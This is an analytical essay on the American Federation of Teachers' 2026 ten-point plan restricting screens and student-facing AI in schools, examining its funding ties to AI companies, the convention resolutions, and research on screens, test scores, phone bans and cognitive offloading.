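"Capture" is a stronger charge than conflict of interest because it means the union has come to serve its funders at its members' expense. The ten-point plan Weingarten announced on May 27, 2026 is evidence against this charge, since a captured union would have been very unlikely to propose taxing some of its funders or keeping their products away from young children. But the plan left teachers free to use AI and allowed supervised use by older students, so it spared the part of the funders' business that the academy most directly helps.

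The union also kept the companies' money, which is in tension with its new policy. Weingarten's plan called for the federal government to develop AI safety research and teacher training independently of AI developers. In a July resolution, delegates backed a research consortium "free from corporate influence or industry funding". If industry money can bias research on AI, it can presumably bias a course on AI too. Yet the same resolution committed the union to promoting the academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative" for training and research, and set no date or condition for ending the companies' funding.

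The union could reasonably reply that it would prefer public money but cannot get it. At the June 2026 panel, Weingarten and John Holleran, an academy instructor, called for more federal investment in AI training, according to Share My Lesson. A lack of public money would explain why the union takes the companies' money, but not why the contracts should stay private.

The members' resolutions came about eight months before the change in policy, but no source shows that they caused it. When Weingarten launched the plan, she argued that technology had been "a huge experiment on kids", and Sparks did not report her mentioning the affiliates' votes. In the July resolution, delegates cited the concerns of researchers, educators, parents, health workers and religious leaders, including Pope Leo XIV, but not the votes. The new policy also did not match the CFT's demands well. The CFT wanted the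 union to refuse the money and disclose its partnerships, and the union did neither. It opposed AI tools for young children, which the CFT had not asked for.

The union had already lost the Gates Foundation's money because members objected, and in *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney (2026) urged teachers to show the same outrage over AI. The California votes had no obvious effect at first. In January 2026, three months after the CFT's resolution, the AFT signed a Consortium for School Networking letter to two senators. According to Cherkin and Champney, the signatories distinguished unsupervised entertainment at home from "carefully curated use of technology in schools". Cherkin and Champney thought the signatories were trying to deflect responsibility for the harm that school technology does.

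Worry about students is a more likely cause, and it was common among members who didn't object to the funding. At the academy's first seminar in autumn 2025, Pilato said that the union discouraged using chatbots with students because of concerns about safety and adolescents' mental health, although the program included a few other tools for students. Jessica Tran, a Queens teacher at the seminar, was glad of the academy and used AI to translate lessons, but she told Gothamist that students who passed off AI's work as their own were "not really learning". *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) reports that teachers at an academy workshop in May 2026 liked AI for planning lessons but feared that it would weaken students' critical thinking. Weingarten's plan fits these teachers' views much better than it fits the California resolutions, because it restricts what children use and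 leaves the teachers' training in place.

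## What the union proposed to restrict in 2026

Weingarten presented her plan on May 27, 2026, in a speech of nearly an hour at the National Press Club in Washington, D.C. Six of its ten points are mainly about technology. The other four describe the schooling she wants more of, and some of them were old causes. She had called for a large expansion of community schools, for example, in her first speech as president 18 years earlier. Weingarten (2026), in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, proposed:

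1. No screens, including for online tests, from prekindergarten through second grade, unless there is "a compelling reason". Her example was giving a child with special needs the most effective support.
2. No student-facing AI in elementary schools. Educators must supervise all other student-facing AI, including lessons in digital literacy. Until at least age 16, there should be a total ban on "social companion" chatbots, which she defined as computer programs that simulate human relationships.
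3. Active learning, such as projects and career-related courses, as the norm in every grade, with new ways of judging schools to match.
4. A solid grounding in literacy, numeracy and civics.
5. Attention to well-being, for instance through community schools, which connect families with health care and other services.
6. Protection for intellectual property and academic freedom, and support for educators to understand technology and decide how to use it in their classrooms.
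7. A "gold standard" for the safety and privacy of AI in schools. Providers that cannot meet it should not be eligible to serve schools.
8. An independent research consortium on effective teaching, which would also study the effects of AI, screens and technology on students. The industries that make the products should not pay for the research.
9. Adequate state and federal funding, which neither AI nor private school vouchers should drain.
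10. A "tech tax" on large technology companies' earnings and some of their business operations, to pay for harm and disruption such as lost jobs.

Weingarten said, "I'm not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire." She described AI as "here to stay", much as she had in 2023, and wanted educators to understand it and have a say in how schools use it. Her plan included the academy as the way to do this. She repeated the disclaimer and all ten points in *Where We Stand*, her column in the AFT's magazine.

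The disclaimer is accurate for teachers and older students, but for a nine-year-old at school, the plan does amount to an AI ban. The AFT wrote in its press release on the speech, *'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On'*, that she had demanded an "immediate end" to student-facing AI in elementary schools, though the speech itself had no timetable.

In July, Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten said Newark Public Schools visit confirmed her fears about AI* (2026) made the plan sound much stricter for teenagers than it was, listing "a ban on AI chatbots through age 16" among its points. Weingarten had asked for that ban only on social companion chatbots. Under the plan, a 15-year-old could still use ChatGPT in class if a teacher supervised and the product met the union's safety standard.

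The union has not been consistent about the age either. Its web page on the plan, *Devices Down. Eyes Up. Hands-On* (2026), uses "through age 16", which taken literally would include 16-year-olds. The press release uses "under 16". Delegates later adopted "at minimum until age 16", which is closest to the speech and allows a higher limit.

### The visit to Newark

The day before the speech, Weingarten visited Park Elementary School in Newark, New Jersey, to watch students use Khanmigo, the Khan Academy chatbot that the AFT had helped promote. The school district announced the visit in a press release that day. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions* noted that she sounded much more negative about AI in her speech the following afternoon.

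According to Newark Public Schools, students told the visitors that Khanmigo had helped them with algebra, scientific notation and the Pythagorean theorem by guiding them through problems rather than just giving answers. In the remarks the district quoted, Weingarten praised the "incredible work educators are doing" and called the visit "very instructive", but did not praise the chatbot.

In June she was blunter. "The classroom is very quiet, and it's basically a super duper tutoring center," she said, as Chalkbeat reported. Students had told her that Khanmigo reinforced their skills but taught them nothing new. She saw them get excited only when a teacher took a few of them aside for a science experiment.

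Neither account is very good evidence about Khanmigo. The district chose which students to quote, and an executive from Khan Academy was on the tour. Weingarten had a speech to give the next day, and the room may have been quiet because the children were concentrating. Newark has said that math scores improved during its pilot but has not released the data.

Weingarten already had the plan when she visited Newark, because she told the superintendent, Roger León, what she was about to say in public. The district is an example of how the plan would affect schools that have invested in AI for students. Newark first tried Khanmigo in grades 5 to 8 at one school in 2023–24, and the next year expanded it to 13 more schools and to grades 3 to 8. Under Weingarten's plan, the district would have to take the chatbot away from at least the youngest of these students.

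### What the bans would cover

The proposed ban on screens would end after second grade and has an exception for compelling reasons, while the ban on student-facing AI would last through elementary school with no exception. Weingarten did not define "screens", "student-facing AI" or "elementary schools", so it is unclear how the bans would apply in several ordinary situations.

The screen ban rules out a first-grader practicing phonics on a tablet, whether or not the app uses AI. Even if the app teaches letter sounds very well, that probably wouldn't count as a compelling reason to use it, since Weingarten's example concerns the needs of a particular child. If every good app counted, the ban would restrict very little.

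Weingarten also wanted educators to make "classroom-based decisions" about technology, but she did not say in her speech what would happen if a teacher chose to use a tablet. In its press release, the AFT added that teachers would decide "within the bounds of informed state and local policies and guardrails", so a district's ban would override the teacher's judgment. That is a retreat from the 2024 guardrails, in which the union's committee left such decisions to educators.

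The wording also leaves unclear whether "no screens" for students bans only devices in children's hands or also stops a teacher from showing a short film on the classroom projector.

The ban clearly covers online tests for second-graders, because Weingarten named online assessments in it. Teachers usually cannot refuse to give a test that their state or district requires, so the union would have to persuade those authorities to use paper or have teachers test children in person. The ban would also affect literacy screening, which the union supports. At the July convention, delegates unanimously backed funding for it from preschool through third grade, Sparks reported. Newark uses an AI program, Amira Learning, for such screening. Under the plan, second-graders could not take a test like this because it is on a screen. Third-graders could take an ordinary online test, but probably not one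 that an AI program gives them.

The AI ban most clearly covers a case like a fourth-grader using Khanmigo. Sparks gave digital tutors as an example of what the union meant by student-facing AI. The ban would apply even if a teacher sat beside the child, since Weingarten accepted supervised use only outside elementary school. It would also apply if Khanmigo were proven to raise test scores or its developer signed a safety agreement. Weingarten wanted the ban "not only to prevent harm" but also to build skills such as persistence and forming relationships. That second reason would apply even to a perfectly safe tutor if children who use it spend less time struggling with a problem or asking each other for help.

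Park Elementary, however, teaches children from prekindergarten through eighth grade. American students usually learn the Pythagorean theorem in about eighth grade, so some of those who praised Khanmigo were probably 13 or 14. If "elementary schools" means buildings, these students would lose the chatbot while students of the same age in a separate middle school could keep it. If it means grades, someone has to decide whether elementary school ends after fifth grade or later. The second reading makes more sense because Weingarten's reasons concern children's development, but it would mean that her ban may not cover some of the students she watched during her visit.

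The most serious gap concerns disabled children. A first-grader who cannot hold a pencil might dictate her work to speech-to-text software. The exception for special needs clearly allows her to use a screen, but the AI ban has no such exception, and speech recognition is a form of AI that she uses herself. The union very probably does not want to take this software away from her, and federal law requires schools to provide the assistive technology that a disabled child's education plan calls for. The union could solve the problem by defining student-facing AI as chatbots, tutors and other programs that converse with or teach a child.

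The resolution that delegates passed in July again made an exception to the screen ban for disabled students, but not to the AI ban. It also narrowed the exception slightly. The AFT's May wording allowed a screen when it was the most effective way to support a child, while the resolution allows screens only "where necessary". A student who can write by hand, but slowly and with pain, would more easily qualify under the May wording.

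Teachers could keep planning lessons with a chatbot. The first-grade teacher who made flashcards with AI at the San Antonio workshop could still print them and hand them out. The plan's wording does not make clear whether AI is student-facing when a teacher types her third-graders' questions into a chatbot and reads out the replies. Only the teacher uses the software, but the children ask the questions and hear the chatbot's answers.

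A seventh-grade class could use a chatbot under a teacher's supervision, but Weingarten did not explain what supervision involves. One teacher cannot read 30 conversations at once, though she could walk around the room or read the transcripts afterward if the product keeps them. Homework is a bigger problem because no teacher is present. A strict interpretation of supervision would limit AI to the classroom, while a loose one would allow almost any use the teacher had assigned.

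The resolution is even vaguer on this point. In the main clause on student-facing AI, delegates called for "strict guardrails" but mentioned supervision by educators only for digital literacy programs. Elsewhere they described AI as a "carefully supervised tool", so they probably did not mean to weaken the requirement.

The same seventh-graders could not use a social companion chatbot, even with a teacher watching. This ban would cover everyone under 16, regardless of grade, and Weingarten did not limit it to schools. A school can block an app on its own devices but has little control over a 13-year-old's phone at home, so the union would need legislators to act or companies to turn young users away.

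### The research consortium and the tech tax

Weingarten argued that it made no sense for 50 states or 13,000 school districts each to study how much screen time suits children of different ages. She thought the federal government should do it, but said that the Trump administration had "decimated" the Education Department's research arm and refused to distribute $289 million that Congress had approved for education research. She suggested either creating a new body with public and philanthropic money or returning the existing federal institute to its original purpose of giving contracts to good researchers. In either case, she would make screens, technology and AI the top research priorities.

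The condition that industry should not pay is sensible but not simple to apply, because much philanthropic money for education comes from fortunes made in technology. The Gates Foundation, for instance, gave Newark $25,000 before the district expanded Khanmigo, and Bill Gates made his money at Microsoft. Neither Weingarten nor the July resolution specified whether a foundation like this would count as part of the industry.

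The consortium could also conflict with the AI ban. The best way to find out whether an AI tutor helps fourth-graders is to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest. That experiment would put student-facing AI in elementary schools, and the plan makes no exception for research. The ban would therefore be hard to revise, because American researchers could not easily collect the evidence that might justify lifting it.

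The tech tax was the least detailed of the main proposals. Weingarten said it could apply to "earnings, some business operations, hardware or data processing", but she named no rate, and Sparks noted that it was unclear whether only companies that develop AI would pay. Weingarten said in the speech that the union's partners Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in principle to its safety standards. A spokesman told Chalkbeat that the agreement did not cover the tax, which the union had not asked the companies about.

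She argued that if technology companies harm other people with AI and keep the profits, they should pay the tax. She cited an estimate, without naming its source, that 16,000 workers a month would lose their jobs. She also mentioned retirees with rising energy bills, communities short of water and taxpayers who would have to support people out of work.

This principle is reasonable, but some of the possible taxes fit it better than others. A tax on data processing would rise roughly in line with electricity and water use, and would give companies a reason to use less. A tax on earnings would raise money from the companies most able to pay, whether or not they had displaced any workers, and would collect nothing from an AI company that was losing money. Neither tax would correspond closely to the number of jobs lost.

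In July, delegates broadened the proposed tax but didn't define it more precisely. They called for a "substantial" tax on major technology corporations, profits from AI, large automation systems and data centers. A retailer with automated warehouses might have to pay under that description. They also listed many more uses for the money, including public schools, retraining, pensions, health care, affordable housing and climate measures. The union has a financial interest in the tax because some of these uses would benefit its members, who work in schools and hospitals and rely on public pensions.

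### How the plan became union policy

Affiliates and the executive council had until June 4, eight days after the speech, to submit resolutions for the convention in Washington. The council's resolution included Weingarten's restrictions on screens and AI, her tax and her research consortium, along with clauses on issues including data centers and AI in warfare. It left out her proposal to change how states judge schools. Two affiliates submitted alternatives, which the AFT printed in its book of proposals.

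The Washington Teachers' Union wanted the AFT to campaign to block the use of AI until strict regulations had passed. The proposal did not limit the block to children or even to schools. Read literally, it would have committed the AFT to opposing the use of AI by teachers to plan lessons and by nurses in hospitals, and the academy could hardly have continued in its present form. The proposal also did not define "strict". Since the federal government had shown no interest in regulating classroom AI, the block might have lasted for years.

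The Washington local argued that schools were using AI to "fix" a lack of time and staff, and that these shortages led educators to "cut corners". It wanted the AFT to focus on reducing members' workloads rather than promoting AI tools. Teachers with fewer students and more time to plan might not need a chatbot to write their lessons. This argument is a more basic challenge to the academy than the complaint about corporate money, because it would still apply if the union paid for the training itself.

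The Illinois Federation of Teachers was much less hostile to AI and acknowledged that it could have benefits. Its proposal was mainly about who makes decisions. It affirmed workers' right to refuse unnecessary, unsafe or untested AI systems that an employer adopted without consultation. It said that people must make critical decisions in education, such as those on grading, discipline and hiring. It also asked the AFT to set up a working group on AI and automation, with members from all the union's occupations.

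The council's draft did not include a right to refuse, and its limits on AI in decisions about workers were weaker than the Illinois proposal's. It opposed AI systems that affect hiring, discipline or dismissal unless workers had a real say and had negotiated protections. A local could therefore agree to let software rank job applicants. The Illinois proposal would have opposed this if the software made the hiring decision.

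The convention's Labor and the Economy Committee recommended the council's draft without changes. Its report listed both affiliates' proposals as "precluded" by that recommendation, meaning delegates would not vote on them if they passed the council's resolution. Delegates passed it on July 18 as one of 17 resolutions, according to the AFT (2026). The AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) does not include either affiliate's proposal, or a separate proposal from the Ohio Nurses Association on how to evaluate AI in health care.

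Delegates usually vote by voice or a show of hands, and the union does not appear to have published a count. This makes it hard to know how much opposition there was, or whether it came from members who thought the resolution was too strict or too mild.

The final text keeps one sentence of the Illinois proposal, the one on the right to refuse, and this is the only addition to the council's draft. The sentence is not in the committee's report, so someone must have added it later, most likely through an amendment on the convention floor. The union's summary of that day's business does not mention such an amendment.

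The Illinois federation's original clause asked the AFT to affirm workers' right to refuse, as if they already had it. The clause delegates adopted differs only in promising to "fight for" the right. This is more realistic, because a teacher who refuses to use software her district requires could well face discipline. The right would also be fairly narrow. It would not protect a teacher who objects to a product that her district has tested and discussed with the union, whereas the Washington local had wanted the AFT to support every member who opts out of AI.

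None of the adopted text seems to come from the Washington proposal. The resolution demands environmental limits on data centers, which the local also cared about, but the council had already included them. Delegates did not take up the proposal's block on AI, its promise to help locals fight data centers near their schools, or its criticism of the AFT's ties to AI companies.

Neither affiliate had asked for a ban specific to elementary schools or an age limit on companion chatbots. The Washington local would have blocked AI for everyone, at least for a time, and the Illinois federation concentrated on workers' rights, though it also warned that people were confiding in AI instead of other people. The age limits came from Weingarten and the council. Judging by these three proposals, the affiliates were more concerned with employers imposing AI on staff.

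The right to refuse is also the part of the resolution that locals can most easily pursue themselves, because a contract can protect a teacher who refuses to use a product. Weingarten expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026, and the teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, had recently won contract language on AI, as Sparks reported. Locals would find it harder to use a contract to decide what software a second-grader uses, because districts usually treat that as a curriculum question, which they do not have to negotiate. To get the bans on screens and student-facing AI, the union mostly has to persuade school boards and state legislatures.

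## Screens, attention and test scores

Randi Weingarten wrote in *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (2026) that her unease about children and technology turned into alarm while she was talking with Jonathan Haidt at a session of the AFT Book Club. She called it "my OMG moment." Haidt is a social psychologist whose bestseller, *The Anxious Generation*, blames smartphones and the loss of unsupervised play for a rise in anxiety and depression among the young. The session took place on August 24, 2025, according to the Albert Shanker Institute (2025), which Weingarten also heads. The union had announced the academy less than seven weeks earlier, and the academy had not yet taught a course.

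According to the AFT's *Fighting the addiction*, Haidt said that phones interrupt children's attention and crowd out the play through which they learn to follow a plan, resist temptation and settle conflicts. He also linked growing reliance on smartphones to test scores that kept falling after schools reopened from the pandemic. He wanted no smartphones before age 14, no social media before 16, no phones during the school day, and more freedom for children to play and do things by themselves. The union's account of the session does not mention school laptops or AI.

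A month earlier, in July 2025, Weingarten told Sparks that the big issue was addictive design, and that the computer on a student's desk was not like the phone in her pocket. But she already expected schools to reconsider, "one step at a time", how much they relied on screens, including for interim exams. The later proposal to end online tests for the youngest children is a large step in that direction.

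Haidt's talk is probably not the whole explanation, because the union was still defending school technology five months later. In January 2026 it signed the letter to two senators that distinguished "carefully curated" classroom use from entertainment at home. By May, Weingarten was citing another author, Jared Cooney Horvath, to argue that classroom devices might themselves have harmed learning. Horvath had testified to a Senate committee in January, so his work may have done more than Haidt's to turn her against screens in class. Weingarten says only that she read research, talked with parents and educators, and looked into her grandchildren's experiences.

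### From phones to laptops to chatbots

In her May speech, Weingarten began with phones and social media, which she said were making children solitary, anxious and impatient with schoolwork. Schools then added laptops, she said, and test scores fell. She argued that AI could make these problems worse, because a chatbot can spare children the effort of thinking as well as distract them. She therefore wanted young children to have no screens or chatbots at school, and to learn from people, paper and play. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* said she treated worries about AI and the backlash against classroom screens as common causes.

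Claims that phones, school laptops and chatbots harm children each need their own evidence. Social media on a phone could be bad for a child even if a math program on a school laptop isn't, and laptops could be bad for her even if chatbots aren't.

### Horvath's comparison of the states

*What If Ed Tech Does More Harm Than Good?* (Hess, 2026) describes Horvath as a neuroscientist and former schoolteacher who runs an education consulting company. His Senate testimony has well over 2 million views on C-SPAN's YouTube page, according to Chalkbeat's *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts* (2026).

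The evidence Weingarten cited comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of reading and math that samples of fourth- and eighth-graders take, usually every two years. For each state, Horvath's *When Correlation Repeats Across 50 States* compares scores before and after the year when he judged that digital technology had become central to schooling. Scores had been rising for years before that point and fell afterward. By his estimate, fourth-grade scores fell by 1.45 points a year in math and 1.07 in reading, and eighth-grade scores fell by 1.81 points a year in math and 1.16 in reading.

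Horvath compares this with seatbelt laws. If states pass the same law in different years, and deaths fall in each state soon after its own law passes, then the law is a better explanation than an event that affected the whole country at once. That reasoning is sound, but it applies here only if his data show the same pattern.

Year zero may not mark when devices became central to a state's schools. No database records that date, so Horvath mostly used the year when the state began giving its annual tests on computers. In Utah that was 2014, when a new test required every school to have the equipment, as he told Fortune (2026). But a school may buy laptops for testing and hardly use them in lessons, or it may already have taught with them for years. Horvath had told the senators that the analysis tracked the arrival of one device per student, and he has since corrected that testimony. Many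 states also began testing the new Common Core standards when they moved their tests online, so year zero often marks a change in what schools taught as well.

The more serious problem is that scores began to fall across the country at about the same time. Suppose scores everywhere rise by one point a year until 2013 and then fall by one point a year, for reasons unrelated to computers. A state that moves its tests online in 2015 will show a net gain of two points over the six years before the change and a loss of six points over the six years after it, so computers will seem to have caused the decline. If most states switch within a few years of the national peak, the average across states will show a similar pattern.

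Distinguishing between these two explanations requires comparing states in the same year, which a before-and-after comparison does not do, however many states it includes. If scores fell in the states that had already switched while they kept rising in those that had not, technology would be a likely cause. If they fell in both groups, the cause probably lay elsewhere. Horvath does not report this comparison. He does report that moving year zero by a year or two in either direction hardly changes his results, which he takes as a sign that they are robust. It could also mean that the dates don't matter much, as one would expect in a nationwide downturn.

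His claim that the pandemic did not start the decline is better supported, since the decline began years earlier. He left out the 2022 tests to keep the pandemic from affecting his graphs. But he does not mention leaving out the 2024 tests, and the students who took them had also lived through the school closures, so the pandemic could still have made his yearly declines steeper.

### Other suspects

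Weingarten was not quite right when she said that the Education Scorecard, a project by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, "identifies the same correlation" as Horvath. The researchers did find that scores had been falling since 2013, ending two decades of progress, according to *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* (Donald, 2026). But *Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'* (Mahnken, 2026) reports that they singled out two developments other than classroom technology: the spread of social media to younger children and the retreat from No Child Left Behind, the federal law that held schools accountable for test results.

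The second possible cause, the retreat from school accountability, is awkward for Weingarten because she favors it. In the same speech, she praised the later federal law that gave states more freedom over how to judge schools, and she called for going further. She didn't mention that the Scorecard's researchers think weaker accountability may have hurt students. The shorter version of her argument that the AFT's magazine printed that summer still cited Horvath but no longer mentioned the Scorecard.

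Thomas Kane, the Harvard economist who helped create the Scorecard, said "We don’t have a definitive answer" about the cause in Chalkbeat's *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores* (2026). Accountability seems to have helped math most, but the most persistent recent declines are in reading. The case that social media is to blame rests partly on international tests, in which students who spend seven or more hours a day on it score below those who spend one to three, according to *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026). But doing badly in school may lead students to spend more time on their phones. Scores have also fallen in the early grades, where few children use social media.

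That last fact supports Horvath's argument, because some schools give devices to five-year-olds. The timing of the decline fits his argument less well. Schools had bought 4.5 million iPads by 2013, and Chromebooks had reached about 2,000 schools, according to Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out*. With about 50 million public school students in the country, most did not yet have a school device when scores began to fall. Devices may have prolonged or deepened the decline, but they seem unlikely to have started it.

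### A disputed benchmark

Horvath's other main evidence is a summary of 398 meta-analyses, which pool the results of more than 21,000 studies of educational technology. On average, students who used the technology did better than those who did not by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

Horvath nevertheless concludes that most of this technology does worse than ordinary teaching. He explained to the senators in *Written Testimony* that he subtracted 0.42 from each result, a figure he takes to be the average effect of ordinary classroom instruction.

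| Category | Reported effect | After subtracting 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| All educational technology | +0.29 | −0.13 |
| One laptop per student | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Primary years | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | +0.52 | +0.10 |

Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician at Northwestern University who describes herself as skeptical of educational technology, told Chalkbeat that the benchmark is wildly unrealistic. In a carefully designed study, both groups of students receive some kind of instruction, and most effects are small. If one class learns fractions with software and the other learns them in the usual way, a result above zero already means that the software did better. Subtracting another 0.42 counts the usual teaching twice. When Horvath compares screens with paper, he uses zero as the baseline, which is right in both cases.

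Tipton also doubts that anyone should rely on the summary. Education research includes many poor studies, which a good review must strictly exclude, and studies of technology soon go out of date. She said that because Horvath's summary is an overview of other overviews, it is too far removed from the original data for anyone to know what it measures. Her objection applies to both sides, since weak studies are no better as evidence that classroom software works.

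Others have complained that Horvath mixes together things that have little in common. Horn (2026), in *Hot takes blaming edtech lack nuance*, called it irresponsible to average such different programs, though he agrees with Horvath on some points. Carl Hendrick, who praised Horvath's book in Education Next's *A Latter-Day Luddite Pulls the Plug on EdTech*, made a similar criticism of Horvath's international data, saying that practicing with a well-designed tutoring system is quite different from clicking through a quiz game. According to Adam Sparks, in *Edtech is worth fighting for (2 of 2)*, a defense of the industry, one international comparison that Horvath cites concerns time spent on devices at school for leisure. Lower scores in that comparison would be a reason to limit leisure use in class, such as playing games.

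Horvath accepts that he has not proved cause and effect. He told Chalkbeat that social science rarely can prove it, that people should look at the weight of the evidence, and that the burden of proof belongs to the companies selling the products. He thinks the evidence is much closer to proving harm than benefit. His argument about the burden of proof is a good one for a school board deciding whether to buy a product, but it does not help show that earlier purchases caused a national decline.

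Even with the subtraction, his figures give little support for starting with the youngest children, because technology scores close to his demanding benchmark in the primary years.

### Attention, paper and handwriting

Cambridge International, which runs school exams around the world, conducted the survey in which 88% of teachers said their students' attention spans were getting shorter. The 3,021 respondents taught students aged 14 to 19 in 150 countries, and most taught a Cambridge curriculum, according to its *Preparing learners to thrive in a changing world*. They had answered an email invitation, so teachers worried about the subject may have been more likely to reply. After weighting, about one in seven was in North America. Tes' *Teachers across the world see student attention decreasing* (2025) reported that 71% of the teachers blamed technology at least in part, saying that students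 spent too much time on screens. Of the students surveyed, 66% said technology easily distracted them.

These are teachers' impressions of teenagers, which makes the survey an odd basis for a rule about first-graders. A Hechinger Report article that cited the same survey also cited better evidence, a study of American classrooms from kindergarten through second grade. In that study, 75% of teachers said attention spans had dropped since the pandemic, according to AccuTrain's *How to Address Students’ Shortening Attention Spans*, a summary of the article. Teachers can notice such a drop without knowing whether tablets or the disruption of the pandemic caused it. Many scientists are more tentative than teachers about whether attention spans have shrunk, according to Edutopia, although constant access to digital media is a plausible cause.

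Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist whom Weingarten cited, thinks students can still pay attention but are less willing to, because schoolwork is dull compared with what they find online. If he is right, the damage is reversible. He worries that children with a school Chromebook will use it for something more fun if they can. Horvath goes further, claiming that students are off task for up to 38 minutes of every hour on classroom devices. Judging by its title, the study he cites covered unregulated laptop use in large lecture classes, where students have more chances to go off task than an eight-year-old whose teacher is standing nearby.

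Horvath's argument is most convincing on reading from paper and taking notes by hand. Across 377 studies, students understood text less well on screens than on paper, by 0.16 standard deviations. Across 238 studies, students who typed their notes learned less than those who wrote by hand, by 0.21 standard deviations. The note-taking gap doubled when students could review their notes, though only nine studies tested that. The usual explanation is that people type almost word for word but have to summarize when they write by hand. Some researchers dispute these findings, and the effects are fairly small. A drop of 0.16 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

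Both findings are good reasons to give students printed history chapters and notebooks. They apply less to the youngest children, who take few notes and are still learning to read. Weingarten also mentioned Estonian research that linked more screen time among young children to weaker language skills. That research covers the right age group, but parents who talk less with their children may also give them more screen time, so the link alone does not show that screens cause the weaker skills.

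### Taking phones away and handing laptops out

Critics of Haidt make much the same objection as critics of Horvath. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that research on social media and young people's mental health had mostly found small or mixed associations, and that troubled teenagers may simply use social media more. Haidt has replied that experiments also point to harm, and that nobody has offered a better explanation of why young people's mental health worsened in several countries at once.

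School phone bans allow a more direct test of part of his argument. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in American middle and high schools that adopted lockable pouches, in which students seal their phones for the day, with changes in similar schools that did not. Horvath's analysis lacks this kind of comparison. Phone use fell sharply in the schools with pouches, where teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons dropped from 61% to 13%.

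Test scores hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations over three years. Scores rose slightly in high schools, mainly in math, and fell slightly in middle schools. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year before the effect faded. Students' well-being fell at first, but the effect was positive by the second year after adoption. The researchers found little sign of better attendance, less online bullying or improved attention in class, although attention was among their less reliable measures.

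Weingarten had told Sparks in July 2025 that New York's phone ban would be "very bumpy" for the first six months. She would call it a success if, over a year, students were happier and more attentive, came to school more and got into less trouble. She expected data on achievement to come later. The pouches have a mixed record on those measures. The first year was bumpy, and students became happier only after it ended, while attention and attendance did not clearly improve. In May 2026 she pointed to Dallas, where, a year into a ban, students were borrowing 24% more library books. That is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that they were learning more.

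Other studies of bans are more favorable. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) found that test scores in a large Florida school district rose in the second year of a ban, by about 0.6 percentile points according to Allcott and colleagues. Students also had fewer unexcused absences, which may explain much of the gain. Studies abroad found gains in England and Rio de Janeiro but none in Sweden. Schools have decent reasons to ban phones, but they should not expect a ban to raise test scores much.

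None of this refutes Haidt's broader claim, because students who give up their phones at school get them back afterward. Allcott and colleagues also raise the possibility that students switch to watching videos on school laptops. Twenge, a psychologist who testified alongside Horvath, wants schools to ban phones and stop giving laptops and tablets to elementary school students. Her limit on laptops and tablets would last several years longer than the union's screen ban, which ends after second grade.

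Good experiments on classroom devices are much rarer. The Peruvian government gave laptops to rural primary schools under the One Laptop per Child program, and researchers compared randomly chosen schools using data from 2007 to 2019. Miron reports in *Does Providing Laptops Improve Educational Outcomes?* that the laptops had no effect on test scores or on students' chances of finishing school. The share of primary students who advanced to the next grade fell by one percentage point. This is a poor return on a large purchase, but Horvath's graphs suggest a much steeper loss. Rural Peru differs greatly from an American suburb where every child has a Chromebook and fast internet, so a similar experiment in the United States would be useful.

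### What follows for AI

American scores began to fall nine years before ChatGPT came out, so the decline cannot be evidence that AI harms learning. Horvath's comparison of states was not designed to test that claim.

Some objections to screens apply to a chatbot on a laptop, but only because of the laptop. The child has YouTube in another tab, reads from a screen, and may talk less with her classmates. The union would also ban third-graders from practicing Spanish as a group by speaking to an AI program through a loudspeaker, with no screen to look at. Research on Chromebooks, phones and paper is of little use in judging whether that exercise would hurt them.

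Horvath's own table includes some evidence for the other side. Its best result is for intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt exercises to what a student gets wrong and are the closest category in the table to an AI tutor. Horvath accepts that such programs help students practice narrow skills, but he doubts that they deepen understanding. Students in Newark told Weingarten something similar about Khanmigo. Tipton's doubts about the underlying studies apply here too, and most of those studies probably tested software that works quite differently from a chatbot, so they are not good evidence for Khanmigo either.

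The history of school devices is a better argument for caution. Schools bought millions of them before anyone had good evidence about their effects, and more than a decade later the researchers who know the test scores best still cannot say whether the devices affected them. A district could reasonably decide not to repeat this with chatbots. But this only justifies waiting for better evidence, and Weingarten's ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools has no end date. To defend a permanent ban, she needs an objection to AI itself, and the main one in her speech was that a chatbot gives students "an effortless answer".

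## Whether AI does students' thinking for them

"My main concern is not cheating. My main concern is learning," Weingarten said in remarks after her May speech, according to Grabien's *Randi Weingarten on AI and Education*. She named cognitive offloading as the danger. Unlike her complaints about screens, this objection is to AI itself. Researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2024, mostly with teenagers and college students.

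### Offloading, cheating and calculators

*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) uses the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's definition of cognitive offloading, which is using a physical action or an outside tool to reduce the mental demands of a task. Writing a shopping list and counting on your fingers are both examples. Most offloading is harmless. Older tools mainly took over remembering and calculating, but a chatbot can also interpret a question, plan an answer and write it up, which are often the skills students are supposed to practice in an assignment.

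Cheating is a different problem from offloading because it breaks a rule about whose work a student hands in. A girl who secretly copies her brother's essay has cheated without AI. If her teacher lets her ask a chatbot for every answer, she breaks no rule but may learn just as little. A detector such as GPTZero can help with cheating, but not with offloading that the teacher allows.

Calculators are the usual counterexample. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It leaves open whether generative AI will break this pattern. One reason it might is that a student using a calculator still has to decide which number to divide by which, while a chatbot can do the whole word problem, including the part the teacher wanted her to practice.

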